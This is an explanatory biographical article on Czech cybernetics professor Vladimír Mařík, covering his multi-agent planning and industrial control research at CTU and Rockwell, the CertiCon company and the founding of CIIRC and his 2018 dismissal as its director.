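# Vladimír Mařík: His Career in Czech Cybernetics and the Founding of CIIRC

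## Who is Vladimír Mařík, and what did he build at the Czech Technical University before CIIRC?

Vladimír Mařík, born in Prague in 1952, is a Czech professor of technical cybernetics who founded several of the institutions where Czech researchers now work on artificial intelligence (AI). He has spent his academic career at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU), where he set up the Department of Cybernetics in 1999 and led it for fourteen years. In 2013 he founded the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC), a research institute at CTU. He also ran a Prague research centre for the American company Rockwell Automation until 2009. His field is AI for industry, especially software that diagnoses faults or plans production.

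### Cybernetics at a Czech technical university

Cybernetics is the study of control and information flow in machines and living things. Technical cybernetics is its engineering branch. In a servomechanism, for example, a sensor repeatedly measures the position of a machine's arm, a controller compares it with the desired position, and a motor moves the arm to reduce the difference. The field covers the mathematics of such feedback loops, the signals in them, and the computers that run them.

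In Pražská technika (2022), CTU's magazine, the university archivist Jiří Šoukal recounts that communist ideologues in Czechoslovakia condemned cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience" in the early 1950s, partly because its American founder, Norbert Wiener, looked for similarities between calculating machines and the nervous system. After de-Stalinisation, the same regime welcomed it as a tool for planning the economy. CTU introduced it through courses on servomechanisms, and Zdeněk Kotek, head of what became the Department of Control Engineering, did the preparatory work for a separate degree. The ministry approved a course in technical cybernetics in 1966, with branches in measurement, control and computers. Kotek was dean of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering from 1973 to 1985, when Mařík took his first degrees there. This history helps explain why Mařík, a specialist in AI, holds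 a chair of technical cybernetics.

CTU has eight faculties and more than 18,000 students, according to *CIIRC CTU*, a page from RICAIP, a Czech-German research centre in which CIIRC is a partner. A rector heads the university and a dean heads each faculty. Departments such as Mařík's belong to the faculties, while a university institute (*vysokoškolský ústav*) is separate from them and mainly does research. The academic senate, an elected body, approves the university's budget and internal rules, chooses the candidate for rector, and must consent to new institutes. Czech Technical University in Prague's *Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics* traces CIIRC to a senate decision of April 2013. Mařík has been open about his dislike of this arrangement, complaining of "senates with great powers but no responsibilities" in Czech Leaders' *Vladimír Mařík*, an interview from late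 2017.

### From student to head of department

Mařík earned his engineering degree in 1975 and his CSc., the Czechoslovak equivalent of a PhD, in 1979. He became associate professor in 1984, received the DrSc., a higher doctorate, in 1989 and became full professor of technical cybernetics in 1990. These dates come from the staff page of CTU's Department of Cybernetics and, where the two overlap, match the CV published by TA ČR, the state technology agency, on whose research board he served (*prof. Ing. Vladimír Mařík, DrSc., dr. h. c*).

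The subject of his 1979 thesis is uncertain. The National Library of Technology's catalogue entry *Mařík, Vladimír, 1952-* lists several theses under his name, on subjects as far apart as cavitation in centrifugal pumps and the handling of uncertain historical dates. It does not distinguish the theses he wrote from those he supervised, and he has supervised at least 17 completed doctorates. One title, on integrating diverse sources of knowledge, is labelled a candidate's dissertation, the kind of thesis that led to the CSc, but it could as easily be a student's work as his own.

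Mařík's work on expert systems is better documented, though only in outline. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, typically as rules of the form "if these symptoms, then probably this fault", and uses it to draw conclusions about new cases. The hard part is combining several uncertain rules into one judgement. TA ČR credits Mařík with contributing to a number of industrial expert and diagnostic systems, which it doesn't name, and says his interests lie at the intersection of AI with automatic control and decision support.

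In 1997 Mařík became head of the Department of Control Engineering, Kotek's old department. Two years later he founded the Department of Cybernetics, which split off from it, and he led the new department until 2013. The control theorist Vladimír Kučera took over the older department and signed a January 2000 essay on the future of automatic control as its head (Kučera, 2000).

Mařík has named two European distinctions as proof of the department's quality, but the evidence for them is not equally strong. One is the title of EU Centre of Excellence, which TA ČR dates to 2000. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, has an entry with a contract number from that year for a "MIRACLE Centre" at the department. The entry cites the department's publications in AI, its research contracts with Rockwell Automation and Boeing, and its links with more than 25 institutions. The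 project description does not use the words "Centre of Excellence", but the place and year match, so the award Mařík means is very probably this funded project.

The other distinction is the European IST Prize, a Commission-funded award for information technology. The only source so far for the department's win is Mařík himself, who told Czech Leaders that only two other companies had won the prize. That cannot be literally true. The 2004 round alone offered three grand prizes of €200,000 and twenty further prizes of €5,000, according to CORDIS's *Nominations invited for IST Prize*, and Times Higher Education's *Dutch, Danish and French enterprises win European Information Society Technology Grand Prize* refers to twenty winners in 2006. Mařík may have meant only Czech winners. He gave neither the year nor the product. It is also unclear which level of award he meant, since the organisers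 planned, according to CORDIS, to pick 50 to 70 nominees, then twenty winners, then three grand prize winners.

### The Gerstner Laboratory and multi-agent systems

Much of the department's AI research took place in the Gerstner Laboratory for Intelligent Decision Making. Mařík was one of its founders, according to SlidesLive's speaker biography *Vladimír Mařík*, which doesn't give the founding year or the other founders' names. The laboratory is presumably named after Franz Josef Gerstner, the mathematician and engineer who founded the Prague polytechnic from which CTU descends. By the early 2000s, the laboratory was best known for its work on multi-agent systems.

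A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that each make their own decisions and reach a joint result by exchanging messages. *Planning autonomous actions in multi-agent environment* (Pěchouček, 2009) adds the test that an outsider can request a change in an agent's state or behaviour but cannot carry it out for the agent. An ordinary subroutine has to run when another program calls it, whereas an agent may refuse or make a counter-offer. Michal Pěchouček was Mařík's colleague at the laboratory and the other main figure in its agent research.

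Distributing decisions in this way takes time and messages, so it needs a reason. Pěchouček, Rehák and Mařík (2005) give several in *Expectations and Deployment of Agent Technology in Manufacturing and Defence*. The participants may be rivals who will not share their data, the data may be scattered, communication may fail, or a fault may need a local response before a central planner could react. One of their own projects, with funding from the US Navy's research office, involved underwater robots hunting for mines. The robots' acoustic modems carry less data the further apart they are, so a robot that finds a suspicious object has to recruit others into a chain that relays video back to base. The team simulated this and then tried the coordination method on soccer robots.

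Customers often expected agents to solve very complex planning problems, an expectation the three called "obviously incorrect" in the paper.

### ExPlanTech: planning a factory by negotiation

ExPlanTech, a production-planning system, is the laboratory's best-documented attempt to use agents in factories. It developed from an earlier prototype, ProPlanT. The Commission supported a trial to adapt ProPlanT to two industrial sites and connect it to their existing planning software. CORDIS lists a Greek firm, ALTEC, as coordinator. The partners were CTU, the Prague company CertiCon, the Greek firm Hatzopoulos, and Modelárna Liaz, a pattern shop in Liberec. The carmaker Škoda Auto, which biographical notes link to the system, took a derivative of the technology separately and was not a partner.

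The system had four main kinds of agent. Planning agents broke an order into tasks and assigned them. Each resource agent represented something that could do the work, such as a machine or a workshop. Cockpit agents let managers view and change plans on screen, and a fourth kind gave authorised users access to the system from outside the factory.

Modelárna Liaz made dies, casts and moulds for the car industry, nearly every one to a new design. Twenty resource agents represented its capacity, which included three computer-controlled milling machines, a wood workshop, a metal workshop and a dozen designers. A project typically involved five to ten production processes, most of which split into many smaller ones, and Pěchouček and his co-authors put the number of possible arrangements well above 10 billion. Planning was also circular, because the best way to divide a job depended on who was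 free, which in turn depended on how the planner divided it.

The agents got round this by estimating and correcting:

1. The planning agent subscribed to a simple forecast from each resource agent, a straight line relating the amount of work assigned to how busy the resource would be.
2. From these forecasts it worked out the best division of the job and requested the corresponding amounts of work.
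3. A resource agent that could not deliver as forecast refused and sent a counterproposal.
4. The planning agent corrected its forecast and tried again.

The developers reported that the plan came close to the optimum within very few rounds. The planner needed only a rough forecast, rather than a complete, up-to-date picture of every workshop, as long as workshops refused when the forecast was wrong.

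Škoda's engine plant posed a different problem. Its three linked assembly lines, with stores between them, could produce up to 2,000 three-cylinder engines of one type in a day. Management wanted detailed plans six weeks ahead that kept stocks low and avoided needless tooling changes. Here the system worked on two levels. It first used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to produce a rough plan of how many engines of each type to build each day. For 28 days, 50 products and three lines, this took less than a second on an ordinary PC. But linear programming handles only constraints that are proportional to quantities, and a real plant has others, such as late material, slow starts and finishes to the working day, and time lost in changing tools.

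The agents dealt with those. Each represented a line or a store (or, in the 2005 paper, a conveyor belt), received its share of the rough plan and checked it against local conditions. As Pěchouček describes it, each agent announced a priority based on the gap between its planned load and its nominal load. The agent with the highest priority rearranged its schedule first, then asked the agents that shared resources with it to make matching changes. They replanned in turn and sent back their revised schedules, and the exchange continued until no constraint was broken. Nobody had proved that the process could not loop forever, but it worked in practice.

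Pěchouček said in a 2009 lecture that classical methods of operational research could not cope with the complexity of Škoda's plant and its non-linear constraints. According to the 2005 paper, however, a centralised algorithm could have done the job well, and agents were used mainly because the customer had explicitly asked for them. The two statements are compatible, since a centralised algorithm need not be a classical one, but the second greatly weakens the first as an argument for agents. The agents did give Škoda flexibility. It could simulate a change to the plant's layout, see whether it would pay, and then make it without much reprogramming. The case for agents was stronger in a later extension for Modelárna Liaz, which linked the firm to its subcontractors. The subcontractors would not disclose all their plans and capacities, so no central program could have collected the data.

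Both factory systems were in routine use by 2005. SlidesLive gives 2006–2008 as the dates of the work for Škoda and Volkswagen. If those dates are right, they must refer to a later phase.

Author lists are imperfect evidence, but they suggest that Mařík helped to start the line of research and that Pěchouček and younger colleagues applied it in the factories. Mařík is the first of four authors on the main ProPlanT paper, from 2000. He is fourth of five, behind Pěchouček, on *ExPlanTech*, the 2002 account of the Liaz installation. He is not listed on *Agent-Based Approach to Mass-Oriented Production Planning* (Pechoucek, Rehák and colleagues, 2007), the detailed study of the engine plant. The software company Gedas built the final product for Škoda, with design, prototypes and advice from the Gerstner Laboratory and CertiCon.

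### AgentFly

CTU researchers used the same approach in AgentFly, a system for planning flights and avoiding collisions that they developed with the US Air Force, the US Army and the Federal Aviation Administration. Its planner first gives each aircraft a route, ignoring the others. A simulation then runs all the routes to find conflicts. When two aircraft are due to come too close, the agents on board each list possible manoeuvres and give each one a penalty for such things as extra distance, delay and fuel. They choose the pair with the lowest combined penalty. Another version lets several aircraft negotiate together, because avoiding one collision can cause another. If an aircraft cannot or will not communicate, the others predict where it might go and treat that space as a no-fly zone. In one test, the developers placed ten aircraft in a circle and sent each to the opposite side, so that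 all would meet in the middle.

AgentFly was more Pěchouček's work than Mařík's. In a lecture, Pěchouček attributed it to CTU's Agent Technology Center, apparently an earlier name for the group he led. The AI Center FEE CTU, at the same faculty, says he founded it in 2001. Mařík was sixth of seven authors on a 2008 paper about the system and was not an author of a 2006 one. SlidesLive lists AgentFly among the industrial solutions in which he "has been involved", which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that he designed the system.

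The two men reviewed the field in Pěchouček and Mařík (2008), *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies*, and found that industry, despite its involvement, had yet to use much of what agent research had produced. The 2005 paper had already offered one explanation, which was that defence agencies paid for prototypes and learned from them what agents could do, while industrial clients, on tighter budgets, had been promised "a silver bullet solution for their problems".

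## What did Mařík's industrial research with Rockwell Automation and CertiCon produce?

Mařík's university research mostly used agents to plan production. His Prague research centre for Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial control equipment, helped put them to use at a lower level, in the controllers that open valves and start motors. Rockwell's researchers produced a method for designing such systems, software tools for building them and several prototypes, including one for the cooling system of a US Navy ship. None of the prototypes took over the daily running of a plant or a ship, as far as the published accounts show. CertiCon, the software company Mařík co-founded in 1996, did well commercially, but its close ties to the university brought him into conflict with his dean.

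### The Prague research centre

Sources disagree about when the centre began. TA ČR says Mařík founded it in 1993 and ran it until 2009. The speaker biography *Vladimir Marik* lists him as director from 1992, and *R&D Prague*, a Rockwell Automation recruitment page, dates the company's research and development in the city to 1991. These dates could mark different steps, such as a first contract, an office and a formal centre. Only TA ČR gives a founding year for the centre itself, so 1993 is the best date available.

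From 1999 to 2009 Mařík ran the centre while heading CTU's Department of Cybernetics. The centre worked on agents with a Rockwell group in Mayfield Heights, Ohio. *An Intelligent Agent Validation Architecture for Distributed Manufacturing Organizations*, by Maturana, Staron and colleagues, has three authors from each site, with Mařík listed last. He is third of seven on *Rockwell Automation's Holonic and Multiagent Control Systems Compendium* (Vrba, Tichý and colleagues, 2011), which surveys the whole programme. He did not co-write *Holonic and Agent-Based Control* (Hall, Staron and Vrba, 2005), which gives the frankest account of what went wrong. These credits are roughly what one would expect for a research director who contributed to the work without designing each system.

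Some of the expertise later moved to the university. Pavel Vrba listed a Rockwell address in Prague in 2011 and was at CTU's Department of Cybernetics by 2013. There he supervised Petr Kadera's thesis on tools for building industrial agents, *Methods for Development of Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* (2015). In the acknowledgements, Kadera thanked Mařík for guiding him through "nearly all of my academic and professional life".

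TA ČR and CertiCon's website credit Mařík with five US patents, while the speaker biography lists four. None of these sources names the patents, so it is unclear how many came from the Rockwell work.

In January 2025 Rockwell Automation (2025) announced a new Advanced Technology lab in Prague, which will test ideas for future products and work with local universities. The lab joins a site where the company employs more than 150 software engineers, which may well have grown out of the operation of the early 1990s. But the announcement doesn't mention Mařík or his centre, and there is no evidence of a direct link between the two research groups.

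### The trouble with one central program

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs machinery. It repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program, and sends commands to motors and valves. According to Kadera, one PLC typically controls a large part of a plant and may take signals from thousands of sensors. Its program tends to be a single block of code, which makes it cumbersome to change. Adding a machine can mean stopping the plant and restarting the system, and if the controller fails, so does everything it runs.

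Hall and colleagues also pointed out that in a central program, an engineer has to write the response to every combination of failures in advance. A network of 32 valves, each either working or broken, has more than four billion combinations. Spreading the program over several controllers may not help. If the pieces depend closely on one another, the system is no more robust and is even harder to maintain.

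According to the later survey chapter *Industrial agents*, central control optimises production well but responds poorly when conditions change. The case for agents is therefore strong on a warship that may lose half its pipes in a second, but weak in a plant that makes the same thing every day.

### A controller with an agent on top

Rockwell's alternative started from the holon, Arthur Koestler's term for something that is both a whole and part of a larger whole. A cell in an animal's body, for example, has a good deal of independence but is still controlled from above. In a factory, a holon might be a conveyor or a machine together with the software that runs it. Vrba (2013), in *Review of Industrial Applications of Multi-agent Technologies*, notes that multi-agent systems long remained the usual way to put the idea into practice.

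Each of Rockwell's holons, which the company also simply called agents, combined two kinds of program:

1. Ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles a wiring diagram of relays, handled real-time control. It read the sensors and operated the equipment.
2. Above it, a software agent in C++ or Java made the decisions that could wait a little and negotiated with other agents.
3. The two communicated through a table of data in the controller's memory. The ladder logic might report there that a valve had failed, for instance, and the agent might enter an instruction to close another one.
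4. Agents in different controllers exchanged messages in a common language.
5. Neighbouring ladder programs also had a direct link for signals that could not wait for a negotiation. Hall and colleagues acknowledged that this made the holons more dependent on one another.

Separating the agents' negotiation from the lower-level control protected safety, because negotiation can take unpredictably long and a motor has to stop on time. Kadera regarded any loss of speed at the lower level as unacceptable. The separation also had a commercial purpose, since factory maintenance staff already knew ladder logic, the most popular language of its kind in North America, although a newer standard for distributed control, IEC 61499, was available. Rockwell still had to modify the controllers' built-in software so that the agents could run on the same processor.

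The agents arranged and carried out tasks in three phases. An agent that needed a service searched a directory for agents that offered it and requested bids from them. These bids did not reserve any capacity. In the second phase, the agent asked the best bidder to commit, and the bidder could still refuse if it had since committed its capacity to another agent. If every bidder refused, planning began again. The task was carried out in the third phase, which began only after a commitment and could come much later.

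A system with only one directory would stop working if that directory failed, so Rockwell's researchers grouped several directories into teams whose members could take over for each other.

### Cooling a warship

The US Office of Naval Research wanted a chilled-water system for ships that would keep running after a missile strike. Such a system circulates cold water to cool the ship's equipment. SlidesLive lists Mařík's part in this research as "Shipboard Automation" and dates it to 2002–2006.

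The Navy's test system was a scaled-down, land-based copy of the cooling system on its DDG-51 destroyers. It had two cooling plants and 16 services, the points where equipment drew cold water, and 14 of these were vital. Rockwell distributed control among 23 controllers near the equipment, with 68 agents and about 2,000 data points. The plants normally supplied separate zones so that damage on one side would spare the other, and their water was never supposed to mix.

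Maturana and colleagues divided the system into agents. Each cooling plant, with its pumps, valves, expansion tank and sensors, was a single agent. A service agent had valves and flow sensors, while a load agent represented a source of heat and its temperature sensor. Standalone valves in the main loop had their own agents. The T-shaped sections of pipe were passive agents.

When a piece of equipment grew too hot, it requested cold water from its service, and the request passed from agent to agent in search of a route. Kadera explains the pricing in a later version with two chillers, 11 services and 32 valves. Opening a valve or switching on a chiller had a price, and the cost of a route was the sum of these prices. If one route needs three valves at a price of 2 each, and another to the same chiller needs two valves at 4 each, the first is the better bid because its valves cost 6 instead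 of 8. The agents also had to find a return route for the warm water. It could use different pipes but had to end at the same chiller, which would otherwise send out more water than it received.

In Kadera's version, each chiller could supply 100 units of cooling and each service needed 20, so the chillers could serve only 10 of the 11 services at once. The Navy system was designed to drop non-vital or low-priority loads first when demand was too high.

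Each agent checked the condition of its own equipment before joining a route. If a valve was broken, its agent could stay out and the others could look for another route, so broken valves required no special plan.

Leaks took more work to handle. In Kadera's version, a fall in pressure at the chillers revealed a leak, and the agents worked together to locate it and close the valves around it. In the design by Maturana and colleagues, isolating a leak took priority over everything else. Services that had drawn water through the closed section then searched for another route. They could find one only if intact pipes still connected them to a chiller, so the method depended on the ship having spare pipework.

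### Three designs and a simulator

Rockwell's team needed three attempts to find a suitable design. The first put the whole routing calculation in one agent, which needed the state of every valve. This worked, but losing that agent would have disabled the system. The second removed this weakness by dividing the calculation among many agents, but they sent so many messages that finding a route could take a very long time.

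For the third version, the team asked how little information was needed to decide whether a single valve should open or close. They gave every valve the same few simple rules, then did likewise for chillers and loads. This version was simpler than the earlier ones, and the team could extend it by adding more copies of the same agents.

The first test rig was a small physical model on a table. The team learned new things from it, such as which way water flowed for certain valve settings, but it leaked, its valves stuck and its pipes clogged. The team then built a software model of the water flow and heat. Software copies of the controllers ran the same agents and ladder logic that would later go into the real ones. The model was too complex to run in real time, so a synchronising program kept its clock in step with the controllers'. The engineers could also simulate broken components and leaks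 at will.

In the first simulated runs, Maturana and colleagues ordered the system to provide cooling for cruising, for battle and for time in port. It failed all three because of a fault in how the agents searched for routes. A correction solved part of the problem, but more errors then appeared, and the team worked through them until the system behaved as intended. They reported that simulation shortened the design work but did not say by how much. Hall and colleagues cautioned that building the simulation took at least as much effort as building the control system.

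Rockwell then demonstrated the system at the Navy's test site. Kadera calls the tests successful, but the published accounts include no measurements of how quickly the system restored cooling, how much damage it could survive or how it compared with a conventional controller. The tests showed that the approach could work on real equipment, but not that it was better than a well-designed alternative.

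### Prototypes and daily use

*Recent Developments and Future Trends of Industrial Agents* (Leitão and Vrba, 2011) distinguishes systems used in industry from prototypes and laboratory test beds. The table below compares Rockwell's main projects with the planning systems from Mařík's Czech circle and the best-known success from elsewhere.

| System | Developers | Task | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
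| Steel rod mill, Melbourne | Rockwell | Choosing cooling equipment | Advice to operators |
| Chilled water | Rockwell | Routing cold water | Navy test site on land |
| City water treatment | Rockwell | Meeting demand at the lowest cost | Simulation |
| MAST | Rockwell | Routing goods on conveyors | Control of a university conveyor system in Vienna |
| Modelárna Liaz | CTU and CertiCon | Production planning | Routine use |
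| Škoda engine plant | Gedas, CTU and CertiCon | Production planning | Routine use |
| Production 2000+ | DaimlerChrysler and Schneider | Controlling a cylinder-head line | Five years of daily use |

The steel mill project came first, in the mid-1990s. The mill's recipes specified particular cooling boxes, so operators would not run a recipe if one of its boxes was broken, even when other boxes could have done the job. Rockwell gave each box an agent that assessed the box's condition and bid for part of the cooling. A central simulation checked whether the bids would together produce the right temperature curve, and if they would not, the agents bid again. The system only made recommendations, because a mistake could have damaged equipment or hurt someone.

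Vrba wrote in 2013 that the system had increased the use of the mill's equipment. But in 2005 he and his co-authors had written that it did very well in tests, and that releasing it for production would require testing every recipe with every possible set of boxes. The earlier account is more specific, so the increase probably occurred in tests or when operators followed the system's advice.

Leitão and Vrba list 16 agent systems in manufacturing and classify seven as industrial, three as industrial prototypes and six as laboratory test beds. The count of seven is generous, because Production 2000+, which Rockwell did not build, is the only system on the list in which agents clearly controlled machinery in daily use. It reportedly raised productivity by 20%. Of the other six industrial systems, one is the steel mill, four plan or schedule production, and one, for making computer chips, ran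 on a simulated factory floor.

Planning was an easier place to start than control, because a planner can take a minute to correct a mistake, whereas a controller has to respond on time and work with old equipment. Hall and colleagues also described a central problem with the method, the lack of a formal way to turn a customer's requirements into rules for individual agents or to work out from those rules how the whole system would behave. Rockwell could simulate many situations but could not guarantee the outcome in all of them.

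The economics were unfavourable too. Agents are useful only where there are choices to make, and a factory without spare machines or alternative routes would have to buy them first. Customers would pay upfront but benefit only when something changed or broke. They also expected control systems to last more than ten years, and few of their engineers could modify an agent. Hall and colleagues admitted that only "a relative few" customers had shown real interest.

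Mařík's published assessments of agent technology became more sober over time. *Industrial adoption of agent-based technologies* (Mařík and McFarlane, 2005) presented agents as an alternative to the centralised systems that prevailed in industry. Three years later, he and Pěchouček found in a review that much of the technology's potential was still unused. In 2021, Kadera, Jirkovský and Mařík wrote in *Revival of MAS Technologies in Industry* that adoption had "remained low" since researchers first proposed multi-agent systems in the mid-1980s.

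The three saw a new opportunity in Industry 4.0, the linking of machines, products and planning software in factories through networks, data and AI. Their platform connects agents to physical machines using a shared description of products and equipment and the OPC-UA communication standard. This should make agents easier to install, but it does not by itself solve the older problem of guaranteeing what they will do together.

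### CertiCon and the dean's objection

Mařík was one of CertiCon's founders in 1996 and has been its chairman and executive director since 2010, according to the company's website. In *Proti odvolání průkopníka robotizace Maříka se postavila stovka zaměstnanců jeho institutu*, a June 2018 article in the newspaper Hospodářské noviny, Skoupá described its business as mainly software development and electronic circuits. Most of its customers were foreign multinationals. Citing the annual report, she put its 2016 workforce at about 300 and its revenue at more than half a billion crowns. For a company of this size, the factory planning systems it built with the Gerstner Laboratory can have been only part of its work.

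The overlap with CTU caused friction while Mařík was still at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering. The dean, Pavel Ripka, objected that he had too little information about a company that worked with the faculty on many projects. Mařík told Hospodářské noviny that he was open about the firm and that adequate legal arrangements covered the know-how.

The ExPlanTech project shows why a dean might ask, since CTU and CertiCon were separate partners and Mařík had a leading role in both. Partners in such a project have to decide who does which work and who may sell the results, and a person with interests on both sides can influence those decisions without doing anything improper. These close ties also helped get university research into factories, including Modelárna Liaz. Skoupá writes that Mařík's business activities drew mixed reactions among scientists because the links between business and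 research were not always clear. She reports no finding of wrongdoing and gives no details of the legal arrangements Mařík relied on.

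## How was CIIRC founded, and why was Mařík removed as its director in 2018?

In 2013 Mařík left his faculty, where he had clashed with the dean, for CIIRC, a new institute whose director answered to the rector. CIIRC soon attracted grants and industrial partners, but it cost CTU far more than he had predicted. On 4 June 2018 a new rector, Vojtěch Petráček, dismissed him, citing his conduct and unwillingness to cooperate with the rest of the university. Prime Minister Andrej Babiš sided with Mařík, and five months later a settlement gave him the new post of scientific director.

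### An institute outside the faculties

Mařík dates the idea for CIIRC to 2008 and 2009. He told Czech Leaders that he wanted to bring CTU's scattered teams together and open their work to industry. Contracts worth tens of thousands of crowns made no sense to him. Companies needed large, stable teams they could work with for years, and he doubted that a university could offer these while its academic senate might change course every two years. TecniCall (2016), a CTU magazine, names the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University as the main model, along with similar institutes at Stanford and in Tokyo.

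According to a 2023 anniversary report by CTU, Mirek Topolánek was the first to back the idea personally while he was prime minister, an office he left in 2009. CIIRC had counted on money from VaVpI, an EU-funded programme for Czech research centres, but its bid failed. In *Návrh na odvolání rektora* (2017), Jan Kybic gives that bid as the reason for founding the institute. Kybic, a professor at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering and a member of the academic senate, was one of the project's most persistent critics.

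The senate approved the institute on 22 April 2013, and it came into being on 1 July. On 22 September 2014 the government granted one billion crowns, about €36 million, for a new building in Prague's Dejvice district. Construction began that November.

By autumn 2016 CIIRC had more than 130 staff, some from outside CTU. Mařík told TecniCall that the institute would help to "restart" the whole university, and that a philosophy of "small sandpits" would end with desert everywhere. He acknowledged friction with the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, which he blamed on personal attacks against the people behind new ideas. Kybic describes a more practical grievance, which is that the faculty's Department of Control Engineering, once headed by Mařík, expected to get rooms in the new complex, but the rector at the time, Petr Konvalinka, gave them to CIIRC.

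Konvalinka had promised the building for July 2016. The builders handed it over in November, but half of it was still a construction site in April 2017. The ceremonial opening took place around the middle of that year. Mařík later told the senate that CIIRC had submitted the final paperwork at the end of May 2018, days before his dismissal.

### What CIIRC cost the university

CIIRC's supporters usually begin by citing the billion crowns it received from the state. In an open letter of June 2018, CIIRC's leaders and assembly (2018) added that staff had won more than 500 million crowns, mainly for operating costs, on top of the money for the building. Skoupá reports that Mařík's deputy, Vladimír Kučera, estimated that industry had brought in about 20 million crowns over the previous year. Most of the institute's income must therefore have come from public grants.

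Kybic looked at what CTU had to pay. His figures come from a motion to remove Konvalinka that he and three other senators put forward in April 2017. They were making a case against the rector, but Kybic took the main sums from a document by the university's bursar. He put CTU's own share at 421 million crowns or more:

- CTU's contribution to the building, after a VAT refund, was 222 million.
- Renovating the Technical Canteen, which Kybic counted as a related investment, cost 159 million.
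- Moving other units out and buying new kitchen equipment cost 40 million.

Without the canteen, the total falls to 262 million. Kybic also estimated that CIIRC would add 40 to 70 million a year to CTU's costs, including about 40 million to run the building and 22 million in promised support for the institute. That range seems to leave out loan repayments of 37 million a year, which he lists alongside the other items. With them, the annual total would exceed 100 million.

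Kybic also questioned whether the state's billion was all new money. The government had increased the education ministry's budget by only 400 million for the project in 2014, and he thought the other 600 million had probably come at the expense of other investments at CTU. The Faculty of Civil Engineering, for example, had to postpone repairs to dangerous lecture halls. This part of his case is less certain, because he acknowledged that CTU's allocation from the state programme had grown by 842 million and only assumed that the university would have received the money anyway.

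The costs caused such anger partly because of earlier assurances. Kybic quotes Mařík as saying in April 2013, "We do not need money from CTU's budget." That was reasonable if Mařík was still counting on the EU bid, but Kybic doesn't say when the bid failed. In November 2014 the rector, Konvalinka, told the senate that the project would cost CTU 164 million in all and that CIIRC should be able to support itself from 2017. It was also Konvalinka, not Mařík, who decided to sign a construction contract for 974 million before VAT, although the tender had estimated 756 million, and a loan agreement for 190 million, although the senate had approved 160 million.

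Konvalinka stood for rector again in 2017 and lost to Petráček, whom he had once removed from the management of a university project. Mařík had lost the rector who built his institute and now answered to Petráček. The senate that elected Petráček included determined critics of CIIRC.

### The documentary and the dismissal

In spring 2018 Czech Television showed *A člověk stvořil robota* ("And Man Created the Robot"), a documentary filmed over several years about the founding of CIIRC. In it Mařík complained that the senate, out of envy, had not given the institute "a single crown" that year. Petráček said this was untrue. Mařík then told Hospodářské noviny that CTU had given CIIRC millions of crowns for its work, but argued that everything in the film had been true when the crew recorded it.

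Petráček had tried to stop the broadcast. ICT Revue's *Vladimír Mařík odvolán z pozice ředitele institutu informatiky, robotiky a kybernetiky (CIIRC)*, published with Hospodářské noviny on the day of the dismissal, quotes his email to Mařík, in which he called the film "extremely one-sided" and asked Mařík to have it stopped, then reworded the request as an order. Other critics noticed the name of Mařík's company, CertiCon, in the credits. Mařík replied that the firm had helped the new institute by letting it use premises for free.

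Petráček announced the dismissal at a meeting of his advisory council on the morning of 4 June. Mařík arrived partway through and heard some of the reasons. Later that day he was at CIIRC to open a laboratory with a virtual model of Prague, and he took journalists' calls between the ribbon-cutting and the demonstrations.

In his statement, Rector Petráček accused Mařík of repeatedly returning to a "scheme of polarity and struggle between faculties and institutes". He said they had been discussing a fair model of cooperation since the previous autumn but kept starting over. He also accused Mařík of spreading false claims that CIIRC was under threat and of behaviour that went beyond what a superior should expect from a subordinate. Mařík replied that the group who had elected Petráček had long planned to get rid of him, and blamed the law on how universities choose their rectors.

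Mařík told Hospodářské noviny that his dismissal was connected with the film, but Petráček told the newspaper that the film was not one of his reasons, despite his "sharp disagreement" with its content. Skoupá reported that academics generally believed it had played a role. The timing and the rector's attempt to stop the broadcast make that likely, but the dispute began before the film. Mařík had complained to the education minister in March that Petráček was bullying him.

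Petráček gave the university's board of trustees a fuller explanation on 13 June, according to Správní rada ČVUT's *Zápis z mimořádného zasedání konaného dne 13. 6. 2018 v Praze* (2018). He told them his reason was his experience of how Mařík had communicated over the past eight years. Under questioning, he confirmed that in four months as rector he had made no formal complaint about Mařík's work or CIIRC's performance. In September, Petráček declined to add anything to "loss of confidence" when the senate's chair, Jan Janoušek, asked if he wished to.

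Kybic was more forthcoming and listed his own reasons in October on CTU's discussion forum, in a thread with posts by Matoušek and Hlaváč (2018). He called Mařík able and successful, but willing to use almost any means to get his way, including some that others considered unethical. He wrote that Mařík could not compromise or follow instructions and damaged CTU's image in the media, and that CIIRC had become a financial burden and kept asking for more money. Another participant had already objected that such reasons came from other people and only after the removal, and that the rector had yet to explain why he acted so abruptly.

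Michal Pěchouček, Mařík's former collaborator on agent systems, objected to how the press presented the affair. He told Hospodářské noviny that it was untrue to portray CTU as a fossilised institution whose rector had sacked the head of its only modern and successful workplace. He added that excellent research went on in the faculties as well as the institutes. He did not say whether the dismissal was right.

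### Protests and failed talks

By the evening of 5 June, more than half of CIIRC's roughly 200 staff had signed a protest, and two people had resigned. In their open letter, CIIRC's leaders called the rector's arguments vague and pointed out that he had not quoted any statement by Mařík. They also warned that CTU might have to pay a ruinous penalty if the institute no longer served the purpose of the state subsidy. Kybic disputed this, arguing that the state had paid for teaching and research space, not for CIIRC as an institution.

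In an email to all staff, *Přijďte na členů CIIRC s rektorem ČVUT v pá 8. 6. 2018*, Petráček (2018) promised the institute his full support and attached his statement on the dismissal. Kučera agreed to act as director. Before the rector met staff on 8 June, an appeal published by CIIRC (2018) demanded a yes-or-no answer on whether he would reverse his decision. A week later, in a resolution published by CIIRC, the institute's assembly declared that he had still not told it why he had dismissed Mařík. Since everyone had received the statement, the assembly presumably did not count the rector's general complaints as reasons.

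The trustees called the dismissal "unfounded and hasty" and urged Petráček to withdraw it. They warned that instability at CTU could endanger its funding in the next state budget. Eduard Palíšek, one of the trustees at the meeting, had an interest in the matter because he ran Siemens in the Czech Republic, which was building a test factory with CIIRC. On 29 June, the government's research council, whose members included both Palíšek and Mařík, expressed concern about the dismissal.

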